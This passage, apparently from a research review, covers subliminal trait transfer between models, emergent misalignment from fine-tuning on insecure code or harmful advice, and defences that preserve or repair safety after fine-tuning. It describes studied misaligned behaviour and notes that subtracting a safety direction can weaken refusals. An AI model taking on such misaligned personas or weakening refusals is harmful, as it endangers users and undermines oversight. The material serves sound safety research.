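$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change affects the training outputs.

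A simple model might have two weights, *p* and *q*. Its liking for owls is *p*, and its score for some number is 0.1*p* + *q*. If a teacher's *p* rises by 1, its score for that number rises by 0.1. Training a student to match this score mostly raises its *q*, but also raises its *p* slightly, which increases its liking for owls. In a different model, the score for the number might be −0.1*p* + *q*. Training a student built on that model with the same data would lower its *p*, and so reduce its liking for owls.

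The theorem supports the experiments but doesn't fully explain them, because it covers a single small training step and the owl teacher was made by changing its prompt rather than its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns something equivalent to a steering vector. In its tests, the traits that passed to students were those that steering could also produce. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models.

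However, transfer may not strictly require a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small pretrained-only models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% exceeded every control, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between different architectures. These effects were far too common to be chance, but most were small enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary experiment.

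Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues drew random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In three versions of the 160-million-parameter model, these random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In larger OLMo models they passed on only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must lie in how the numbers relate to each other or to the prompt.

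Subliminal learning can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% measured before training. Switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. The researchers found no transfer with full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues did find it in a much smaller model.

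The best-studied traits are simple ones, such as a favourite animal, and Nature Asia notes that researchers still need to find out how more complex traits might pass between models. But developers often train models on text written by other models, and many start from the same few popular base models. If the model that wrote the text has an unwanted trait, filtering the text may not stop the trait from passing to the student. Developers may also miss the trait if they test the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

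## Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning spread misbehaviour differently

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and the training method may affect how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a 2025 post by members of the team behind the insecure code experiment, listed this as an open question because the team had trained all its open models with LoRA. One reader predicted that rank would make a big difference, since a higher-rank adapter would be more likely to learn only the insecure code. If that is right, a small update could spread misbehaviour further than a large one.

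### One dataset, two methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on the original 6,000 insecure coding examples with either a rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning, using one pass through the data in 750 steps of eight examples. Each model then answered the original experiment's eight questions 100 times each. The table shows the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned, pooled over four seeds for a total of 3,200 answers per figure. The controls were trained on secure code for the same requests.

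| Starting model | LoRA, insecure | LoRA, secure | Full, insecure | Full, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.41% | 0.09% | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Pretrained-only | 1.84% | 0.44% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The pretrained-only model shows the same pattern, so the difference doesn't depend on instruction or safety training. The pattern is not perfectly reliable, though, since with one of the five seeds the instruction-tuned LoRA model gave only one misaligned answer in 800.

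In the main runs, LoRA and full fine-tuning used different training programs and different learning rates, 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a LoRA with the full fine-tuning program at 0.00002, 3.5% of its answers were still misaligned. Full fine-tuning at 0.00001 produced seven misaligned answers in 800, compared with one for its secure-code control. The settings therefore don't explain the gap between the two methods, although full fine-tuning at the lower learning rate may spread the misbehaviour slightly.

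A more serious problem is that the fully fine-tuned model often answered ordinary questions with code. In the first seed it did so 702 times out of 800, leaving only 87 coherent answers in prose. Counting only coherent prose makes the gap smaller. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 6.1% of the LoRA model's prose answers were misaligned, compared with 1.6% for full fine-tuning. At 0.000003, full fine-tuning gave six misaligned answers out of 196 (3.1%), about half the LoRA rate, though six answers are too few for a precise comparison.

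However, code answers probably weren't masking much misalignment. Asking a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason step by step raised the share of answers in prose to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. A LoRA version of the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time without that request.

The judge model adds uncertainty. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and disagreed with 20 of the 80 that the judge had called misaligned. Errors of that size could noticeably change the 3.4% figure, but error rates would have to differ greatly between LoRA and full fine-tuning to produce the gap.

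### Movement along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether training moved the model towards a misaligned persona. They computed a persona direction from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then took its cosine similarity with the drift, which is the change in average activations caused by fine-tuning. Measuring drift requires a fixed set of texts, called a probe. The original probe was the set of answers used to compute the direction. A second, independent probe contained 200 answers that the instruction-tuned model had given to other questions before fine-tuning.

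| Training on insecure code | Original probe | Independent probe |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original probe, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the independent probe, every method moved it away, but full fine-tuning still moved it furthest. The order of the methods is therefore better established than the direction of movement. In the pretrained-only model, rank-32 LoRA moved the model towards the persona on the independent probe (+0.12) and full fine-tuning moved it away (−0.18), as on the original probe.

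Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, by almost the same amount on average. The movement away is therefore a general effect of this kind of training, not evidence that the model learned insecure code while rejecting the persona. Only LoRA's movement towards the persona on the original probe was specific to insecure code, since LoRA on secure code hardly moved the model along the persona direction. Even with insecure code, the LoRA drift had a cosine of 0.11 with that direction, so only about 1% of its squared length lies along it.

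The direction affects behaviour. Adding it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the one it came from made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size.

### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain the results by how far the natural solution to the training task lies from general misbehaviour in the model's representations, and by how much capacity the method has to learn something new. They call insecure code a covert dataset because nothing in it states a harmful intent. On their account, writing insecure code is a habit that lies far from general misbehaviour, and a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn it separately, so the update strengthens a persona that already tends to write bad code. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit separately.

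Suppose the fine-tuning examples contain twenty kinds of security flaw, each triggered by a different kind of request. A rank-1 update to one matrix can't store twenty separate rules. If the model already has a malice feature that makes all twenty flaws more likely, strengthening that feature may be the best way for the update to fit the examples. An update large enough to store all twenty rules gains little by also strengthening the malice feature. Real adapters change many matrices, so they are less limited than this one.

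Measurements of the training loss partly support this. Before fine-tuning, pushing the model's activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the reduction was not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was almost zero, as expected if the model no longer needed the persona.

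The account also implies that the model never relies on the persona during full fine-tuning, even early in training. Checkpoints saved during training are consistent with this, since misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75%, even at step 11, when most answers were still in prose.

The size of the update is another possible explanation, since LoRA usually changes the weights less. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by penalising full fine-tuning for moving the weights away from their starting values. Misalignment stayed at about 1% or below with every penalty. But even the weakest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, so the penalised models had learned little of the insecure coding that was supposed to make the persona useful.

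### LoRA rank and the amount of training

If capacity matters, misalignment should fall as rank rises, provided the adapter learns the task. In Qwen2.5-32B, at a learning rate of 0.00001, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt then varied the learning rate at the lowest and highest ranks.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
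|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

As the training loss falls, misalignment in prose first rises and then falls. The rank-1 adapter with the lowest learning rate never learned to write code, so it had no misbehaviour to spread. These six runs can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of learning the task more thoroughly, so Drake and Eberstadt describe the result as a combined effect of rank and learning rate.

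LoRA's better fit to the data can't fully explain why it produced more misalignment than full fine-tuning. In the same training program, full fine-tuning ended with a higher loss than LoRA (0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17) and produced almost no misalignment. At a lower learning rate of 0.000003, full fine-tuning matched LoRA's loss, but only 0.75% of all its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.5% for LoRA.

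In an earlier paper, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed much the same explanation but found a different pattern across ranks. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell. The two results could be compatible if Cundy's smallest adapters had not yet learned enough, like the rank-1 adapter at the lowest learning rate.

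Cundy also cautions that the misalignment rate was only around 2% and that two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. High-rank adapters remained significantly misaligned, which should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause.

Model size also matters. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, insecure code caused misalignment in at most about 2% of answers at any rank. The rank with the most misalignment differed between the two 32-billion-parameter models, so a developer can't assume that either a low or a high rank is safer.

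### Openly harmful advice

Full fine-tuning can also spread misbehaviour beyond the topic of the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, 22.1% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25.1% after LoRA. After training on good medical advice, 1% or less were misaligned with either method. Turner and colleagues had already found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning on harmful advice in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Soligo and colleagues had found it in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

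The two methods also seem to change models internally in similar ways when used with this kind of data. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, while training four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful financial and professional advice. Whenever the training made a model dangerous, full fine-tuning and LoRA moved it in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91.

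To explain these results, Drake and Eberstadt propose a second route to broad misbehaviour. In their account, bad medical advice is already close to the model's representation of general misbehaviour, so learning the advice leads to general misbehaviour even when the fine-tuning method has room for a narrow solution. This closeness can't simply be a matter of how openly harmful the advice is. They had the training answers rated for how explicit the harm was, then measured misalignment after full fine-tuning.

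| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Reckless sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicit advice caused less misalignment than either of the other two kinds. A different measure, how strongly the persona direction affected the training loss after full fine-tuning, correctly ranked all four datasets by how much misalignment they caused. But this measure is calculated from the finished models, so it may partly reflect the misalignment it is meant to explain. A random ranking of four datasets would also be correct one time in 24.

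If the account is right, misbehaviour learned from data close to general misbehaviour should spread under LoRA, and misbehaviour learned from distant data shouldn't spread under full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt predicted that training on bad medical advice would cause broad misbehaviour under LoRA before they measured it, but this was a fairly safe prediction because Turner and colleagues had already seen the same thing in similar models.

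The prediction about distant data is riskier, but it is hard to test without measuring the distance before training, and Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure barely distinguishes medical advice from insecure code. Without a better measure, a defender of the account can explain any exception by saying that the data must have been close for that particular model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest this explanation for GPT-4o, which became clearly misaligned after training on insecure code, if OpenAI updated all its weights. The researchers who ran the original experiment believed that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a parameter-efficient method, in which case GPT-4o would not be an exception.

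### Insecure code in other models

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide stronger contrary evidence in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo-3.1-32B and Gemma-3-27B on insecure code, and all three became broadly misaligned. They did not train LoRA versions, and they scored answers on a scale of harmfulness, so their results can't show which method spreads misbehaviour more. But the results do show that full fine-tuning on insecure code can cause broader misbehaviour, so Drake and Eberstadt's result for Qwen2.5-32B is not a general rule. Drake and Eberstadt present their work as a case study of one model family. They also tried Gemma-2-27B, but insecure code caused too little misalignment in it for a useful comparison of methods.

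Li and colleagues propose a different kind of distance, between the training prompts and a user's question, measured in each model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate.

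Li and colleagues also found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment on average when presented as code as when presented as advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment in LoRA-trained models spread more readily to the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to the same topic, such as medicine. Misalignment from insecure code may therefore spread less than misalignment from bad medical advice because code looks less like the test questions, not because its harm is hidden.

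The form of the training data, code or advice, might explain why the choice of method mattered for code and hardly at all for medical advice, though it can't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning gave different results on identical code. Those datasets also differ in how openly harmful they are. Training Qwen2.5-32B with both methods on the rewritten datasets would separate the two explanations. If form matters, full fine-tuning should cause only narrow misbehaviour when bad medical advice is written as code, and broader misbehaviour when insecure programming is written as advice. If hidden harm matters instead, changing the form should make little difference to the gap between the methods.

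## Preserving and re-testing safety after fine-tuning

Developers can try to preserve a model's safety training by modifying the model before fine-tuning, adjusting the fine-tuning data, changing how the model is trained, or repairing it afterwards. Each approach has worked in some experiments. But some methods have left models less safe than fine-tuning without any protection, so developers still have to test the result.

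### Safety built into pretraining

Safety training normally comes after pretraining and uses far less data, whereas safety pretraining changes the pretraining text. To make SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Maini and colleagues scored web documents for risk. They rewrote moderately unsafe documents as safe text with more context, and turned the most unsafe ones into educational articles or dialogues in which an assistant refuses.

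Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. They gave both models the same further safety training and then fine-tuned them on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in SmolLM2 but hardly changed in SafeLM. However, SafeLM averaged only 27.4% on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, well below SmolLM2. Pretraining every new model the way SafeLM was pretrained would also be very expensive.

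The researchers therefore tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to ordinary models by on-policy distillation. The ordinary model, called the student, writes an answer to a safety-related prompt. SafeLM, the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for each next token of that answer. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two:

$$\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here *p*ₗ(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* at position *l*, and *q*ₗ(*v*) is the teacher's. Suppose the student has begun answering a dangerous request with "Sure, here is". It would continue with probability 0.9 and break off with probability 0.1, while the teacher would do the reverse. The divergence at that position is about 1.76, so training pushes the student towards breaking off. A student trained on the teacher's own answers would rarely see such an opening, because the teacher would rarely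 start to comply. This difference between the two kinds of training matters if ordinary safety training mostly affects an answer's opening words.

Later fine-tuning raised the distilled student's harmful compliance rate by an average of 5.00 percentage points, compared with an increase of 11.58 points for the same model after ordinary safety training. The student averaged 48.2% on the three ability tests, far above its teacher's average. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, although both are larger than the teacher and use a different vocabulary.

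Distillation therefore roughly halved the loss of safety, at least for fine-tuning on mathematics. But mathematics reduced safety the least among the harmless datasets Seth and colleagues compared, so fine-tuning the students on law, medicine or general instructions would be a harder test.

### Safety examples in the training data

A developer who can't choose how a model was pretrained can still add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work, a mixture with 3% safety examples made models safer without reducing their performance on the new task. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests, so a developer has to measure how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

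Ordinary examples can also help against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues) compared four defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. The aim was to prevent broad misbehaviour while still letting customers teach the model narrow behaviour and harmless tasks. The best defence overall interleaved the customer's data with examples from a general instruction dataset, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

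For example, an answer separates the aligned and misaligned models well if their perplexities on it are 3 and 9, but not if both are 3. To make this selection, the company needs a misaligned model to compare with, and examples chosen using a model trained on bad medical advice may be less useful against other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad examples in the dataset but adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The instruction is left out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It resembles the control in the original insecure code experiment, where a legitimate request for the flawed code prevented broad misalignment.

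Drake and Eberstadt tested this by presenting their insecure code as a security exercise that the user had requested. With LoRA training, misaligned answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. In two further runs with different seeds, they fell from 5.1% and 5.5% to zero out of 800. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, but even that would be a large improvement. In the pretrained-only model, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.0%.

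Inoculation also reduced insecure code when the instruction was absent, from about 28% to about 10% of the model's coherent code. That helps when the insecure code is unwanted, but inoculation could also remove much of a trained behaviour that a developer wants to keep.

A more basic limitation of inoculation is that the developer has to know what is wrong with the data in order to describe it. Most people would not have expected that training a model on old bird names could make it act as if it were in the 19th century, so they would not have thought to inoculate against it. A developer who does know what is wrong can often delete the bad examples instead. Inoculation is most useful when the same examples teach both something wanted and something unwanted.

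The misbehaviour may also return when a user writes something similar to the training instruction, as it has in certain contexts after other interventions. Testers should therefore try an inoculated model without the instruction, with it, and with requests that resemble it.

### Penalties for departing from the base model

A developer can also change what the training process optimises. The usual way is to add the KL divergence from the base model to the loss:

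$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_0(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the frozen base model, π_θ is the model in training, *R* is a set of reference prompts, *y* is a reply to prompt *x*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal word 99% of the time, and fine-tuning has reduced this to 50%. If the remaining probability in both models is on the same compliant word, the penalty at that token is about 0.64λ. The penalty would be zero if the two models assigned the same probabilities.

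If *R* contains only prompts from the new task, a change in how the model answers harmful requests adds nothing to the penalty. Including harmful requests in *R* makes the penalty protect refusals directly and leaves the model freer to change its answers on the task. This freedom is an advantage over penalising how far the weights move, which kept Drake and Eberstadt's models from learning most of the new task.

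*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 study, bases a defence on this divergence. At each step, the method searches for a small disturbance that moves the model's answers as far as possible from those of a frozen safe model, and trains the model to resist it. A second penalty limits changes to the activations in the most vulnerable layers. The table shows harmful compliance rates (%) after fine-tuning on harmless data with this method, older defences and no defence. The rate before fine-tuning was 4.5%.

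| Defence | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 81 |
| Vaccine | 99 | 94 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Safety-anchored method | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The new method kept harmful compliance below its original level on both datasets and also after training on code, where the rate was 2.5%. The model scored 78% on HumanEval programming problems with the new method, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning. All the compliance rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test of 200 requests. If so, EWC and RepNoise differ by one answer on the medical data, while 14% and 99% differ by 170 answers.

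Vaccine disturbs a model's embeddings during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. The study attributes Vaccine's failure to the direction of the disturbance, which follows the gradient of the training loss. This direction is informative when the data contains harmful examples, but otherwise it pushes the model's representations towards harmful behaviour. SAP has a related problem because it relies on a probe trained to detect harmful examples. Harmless data never activates the probe, so SAP's disturbances become essentially arbitrary.

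This may not be an entirely fair test of Vaccine. Du and colleagues describe it as strengthening safety training before a user fine-tunes the model, whereas the disturbance here seems to be based on the loss on the user's task. If so, Vaccine failed when used at a stage it was not designed for. A developer could easily make the same mistake, and the new model's good performance on medical questions would not reveal it.

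KL penalties are also not always the best defence. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, a KL penalty was one of the three defences that performed worse overall than carefully chosen instruction data.

### Protecting the refusal direction

Instead of protecting the model's answers, a developer can protect the internal signal that controls refusal. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction moves steadily during fine-tuning, and fastest at the start. To hold it in place, they measure how far each activation lies along the base model's refusal direction and penalise any change:

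$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{l,j}\left|\,r_l\cdot h_{l,j} - r_l\cdot h^{0}_{l,j}\right|$$

In this formula, *r*ₗ is the refusal direction in layer *l*, *h*ₗⱼ is the activation at token *j* of the training answer, and *h*⁰ₗⱼ is the same activation before fine-tuning. If the projection rises from 2.0 to 2.6, that token adds 0.6α to the loss. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction add no penalty. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, they can therefore still change freely in 4,095 independent directions in each layer.

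In tests on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, setting α to 0.1 or 0.2 typically reduced the loss of safety without hurting performance on the new task. Values of 1 or 2 protected refusals better, but the models learned the task less well. Du and colleagues then improved the trade-off by applying a strong penalty early in training, when the direction moves fastest, and removing it later. They also added 1,000 safety examples.

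Those extra examples address a weakness in the basic method, which applies the penalty only to the training examples. If these are all harmless, the method keeps harmless requests where they were along the refusal direction, but harmful requests could still move. Another possible weakness is that the direction is fixed, while the model could come to rely on a different one. Du and colleagues report that the improved method stabilised the refusal direction in practice.

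### Steering along persona directions

Steering a model towards or away from a harmful persona during training can have the opposite effect once the steering stops. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues described in 2025, the developer adds the persona's direction to the activations throughout training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training examples favour an activation of 3 along this direction. If steering supplies 3, the weights don't have to change to fit the examples, and the activation returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the developer subtracts 2 instead, the weights have to supply 5. The activation is then 5 after the steering stops, compared with 3 if the developer had not steered at all.

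Drake and Eberstadt saw this reversal when they fully fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice and steered them away from the persona during training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three seeds at the stronger steering setting.

| Model | No steering | Steered away from persona | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 |

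Steering with random directions slightly reduced misalignment, so steering in general doesn't cause the increase. The reduction may have happened because any disturbance made the bad advice harder to learn.

Removing the persona direction altogether gave a better result in a different experiment. If *p* is the persona direction with length 1, the change to the activations is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot p)\,p$$

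Drake and Eberstadt applied this in the later layers while training a LoRA on insecure code, then switched it off for testing. The model gave misaligned responses in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. It still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate, 8.0% compared with 10.4%, so it had learned the task while relying less on the persona. A related method by Casademunt and colleagues had already reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

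Drake and Eberstadt conclude from these results that removing the persona direction helps with insecure code but can backfire with openly harmful advice. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the two experiments used different operations as well as different data and training methods. Training can counteract the subtraction of a fixed amount by pushing back along the persona direction, but if the direction is removed, pushing along it in those layers has no effect. Removing the direction while training on bad medical advice would show whether the data or the operation caused the reversal.

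The same operation can also reduce misalignment in a finished model if it is applied every time the model runs. It cut misaligned answers in the 32B medical model from about 21% to about 10%. This worked only with a direction computed from that model's own misaligned answers, so a developer would have to find the misbehaviour before suppressing it. A direction taken from insecure code training did not help.

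### Averaging weights and adding safety adapters

The simplest repair after training is to move the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

$$\theta_\beta = \theta_0 + \beta\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0)$$

With β at 0.5, every weight is the average of its old and new values. For a LoRA, this means using the adapter at half strength. Averaging needs no further training, but it may remove some of what the model learned. When Nikkumbh and colleagues scaled down their Tiny Aya update, safety returned roughly in proportion to how much of the update they removed. Averaging is therefore worthwhile only if it removes a larger share of the damage than of the new skill.

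A safety adapter is meant to restore refusals without weakening the skill a model gained from fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by damaging a copy of a safe model, then training a LoRA to restore the copy's original behaviour. The adapter's changes are kept only in the layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. Anyone who fine-tunes a model with the same architecture can then add the adapter and use a few safety examples to train one number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength in that layer.

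The researchers tested SafeGene on five models, each fine-tuned on four classification and reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by an average of 7.70 percentage points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.48, with little change in task accuracy. The table shows harmful compliance rates (%) for four of the 20 model-task combinations, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Model and task | Base model | Fine-tuned | With SafeGene |
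|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news topics | 41.0 | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 31.7 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| GLM-4-9B, textual entailment | 23.1 | 24.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 36.7 | 43.7 | 40.4 |

SafeGene made some models safer than their bases, but it recovered less than half of the lost safety in the Llama example. It reduced Llama's rate by less than four points on three of the four tasks. The base models were also not very safe by this measure, so restoring their original behaviour still left many harmful answers.

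The choice of tasks may have made the repair easier. Du and colleagues criticise earlier defences for relying on simple classification datasets, including two of the four used here, and found that many of these defences did much worse after training on conversations that involved reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether SafeGene would still work after training on that kind of data.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. It computes a safety direction once from an instruction-tuned model and packages it as a rank-1 adapter, which users can attach to other models in the same family. Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on public models that people had uploaded for their own purposes. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-tuned version, and the adapter raised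 their scores by about 8.5 points.

Most of that average loss comes from two of the eight models. One of the two is the pretrained-only Llama, which had never been trained to refuse. The other six scored only about one point below the official model on average, and one of them scored 6.2 points above it. So for many of these models, the adapter added caution rather than restoring caution that fine-tuning had removed. The safety score may also miss some changes, because a model whose uploader had deliberately removed its refusals lost just 1.9 points.

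With Qwen models, the adapters that improved safety most tended to cause more unnecessary refusals or reduce general ability. Han and Takahashi also warn that publishing a safety direction could help attackers, since subtracting the same direction can weaken refusals.

### Retraining selected neurons

Another repair is to train the model to refuse again while changing as little of it as possible. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects the neurons in the MLP layers whose activity best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. It groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one shared change for each group, so a layer with 30 selected neurons in three groups needs three learned changes instead of 30. The training data pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers.

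The same neurons and groups can be reused for models fine-tuned from the same base, so only the retraining has to be repeated. In ten fine-tuned models, this lowered the average success rate from 53.8% to 0.8% for harmful requests designed to get around refusals. In the text-only models, the method trained about 400,000 parameters on average.

This is the largest improvement of any repair described here, but the choice of neurons may not be the main reason. Full fine-tuning on safety data worked about as well in the same study, and Guo and colleagues had restored refusals in a fine-tuned Llama with only ten safety examples. Selecting neurons mainly reduces the compute the repair needs and the risk of disturbing other abilities.

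NeST also assumes that the provider controls the model's weights and that attackers can only send it prompts. The results therefore don't show what happens when another developer downloads the repaired model and fine-tunes it again. Developers may need to repeat both the repair and the tests that check it after every update.

### What model cards report

People who download a fine-tuned model often have no information about it beyond its model card, the page that describes it in a repository such as Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% of the cards included safety-specific information. But the safety sections often just warned that a model "may generate harmful content", without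 describing any test. More popular models were not better documented.

In a position paper, Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for models. It would list the models a model was derived from, explain where its safety training came from, and report safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The template also states that safety properties don't transfer automatically and that a fine-tuned model needs a new evaluation. This would correct the assumption that a model fine-tuned on harmless data is as safe as its base model, although the card can report only tests that someone has run.

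Documentation is probably worse for ordinary fine-tunes than for the 500 most popular models. Han and Takahashi found information about safety on only 60 of the 521 pages they assessed for models derived from Llama-3.2-1B.

The test results on a model card usually come from a single training run. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Kang (2026) points out that companies often repeat the same training recipe for each customer or update, so the model in use comes from a different run than the one tested. In a survey of 300 cards for fine-tuned models, only three reported results from more than one run, and none stated how often a run fails to meet a required standard. Kang proposes reporting this failure rate in a "recipe card".

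Measuring how often fine-tuning fails takes many runs. If one run in ten produces an unacceptable model, five runs will all look fine 59% of the time. It takes 29 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten fails. Developers can afford that many runs for a small LoRA but not for a large model, so many of them will have to test each new model before they release it.

A base model's developer could try to require such tests through the model's licence. But Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models used permissive open-source licences, which let people modify and redistribute a model and place few conditions on its use.

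### When a modifier becomes a provider

European law gives some duties to people who modify models. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes someone a provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's interpretation.

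Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

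For someone who crosses the threshold, the duties, including documentation, cover only the modification and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, though, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

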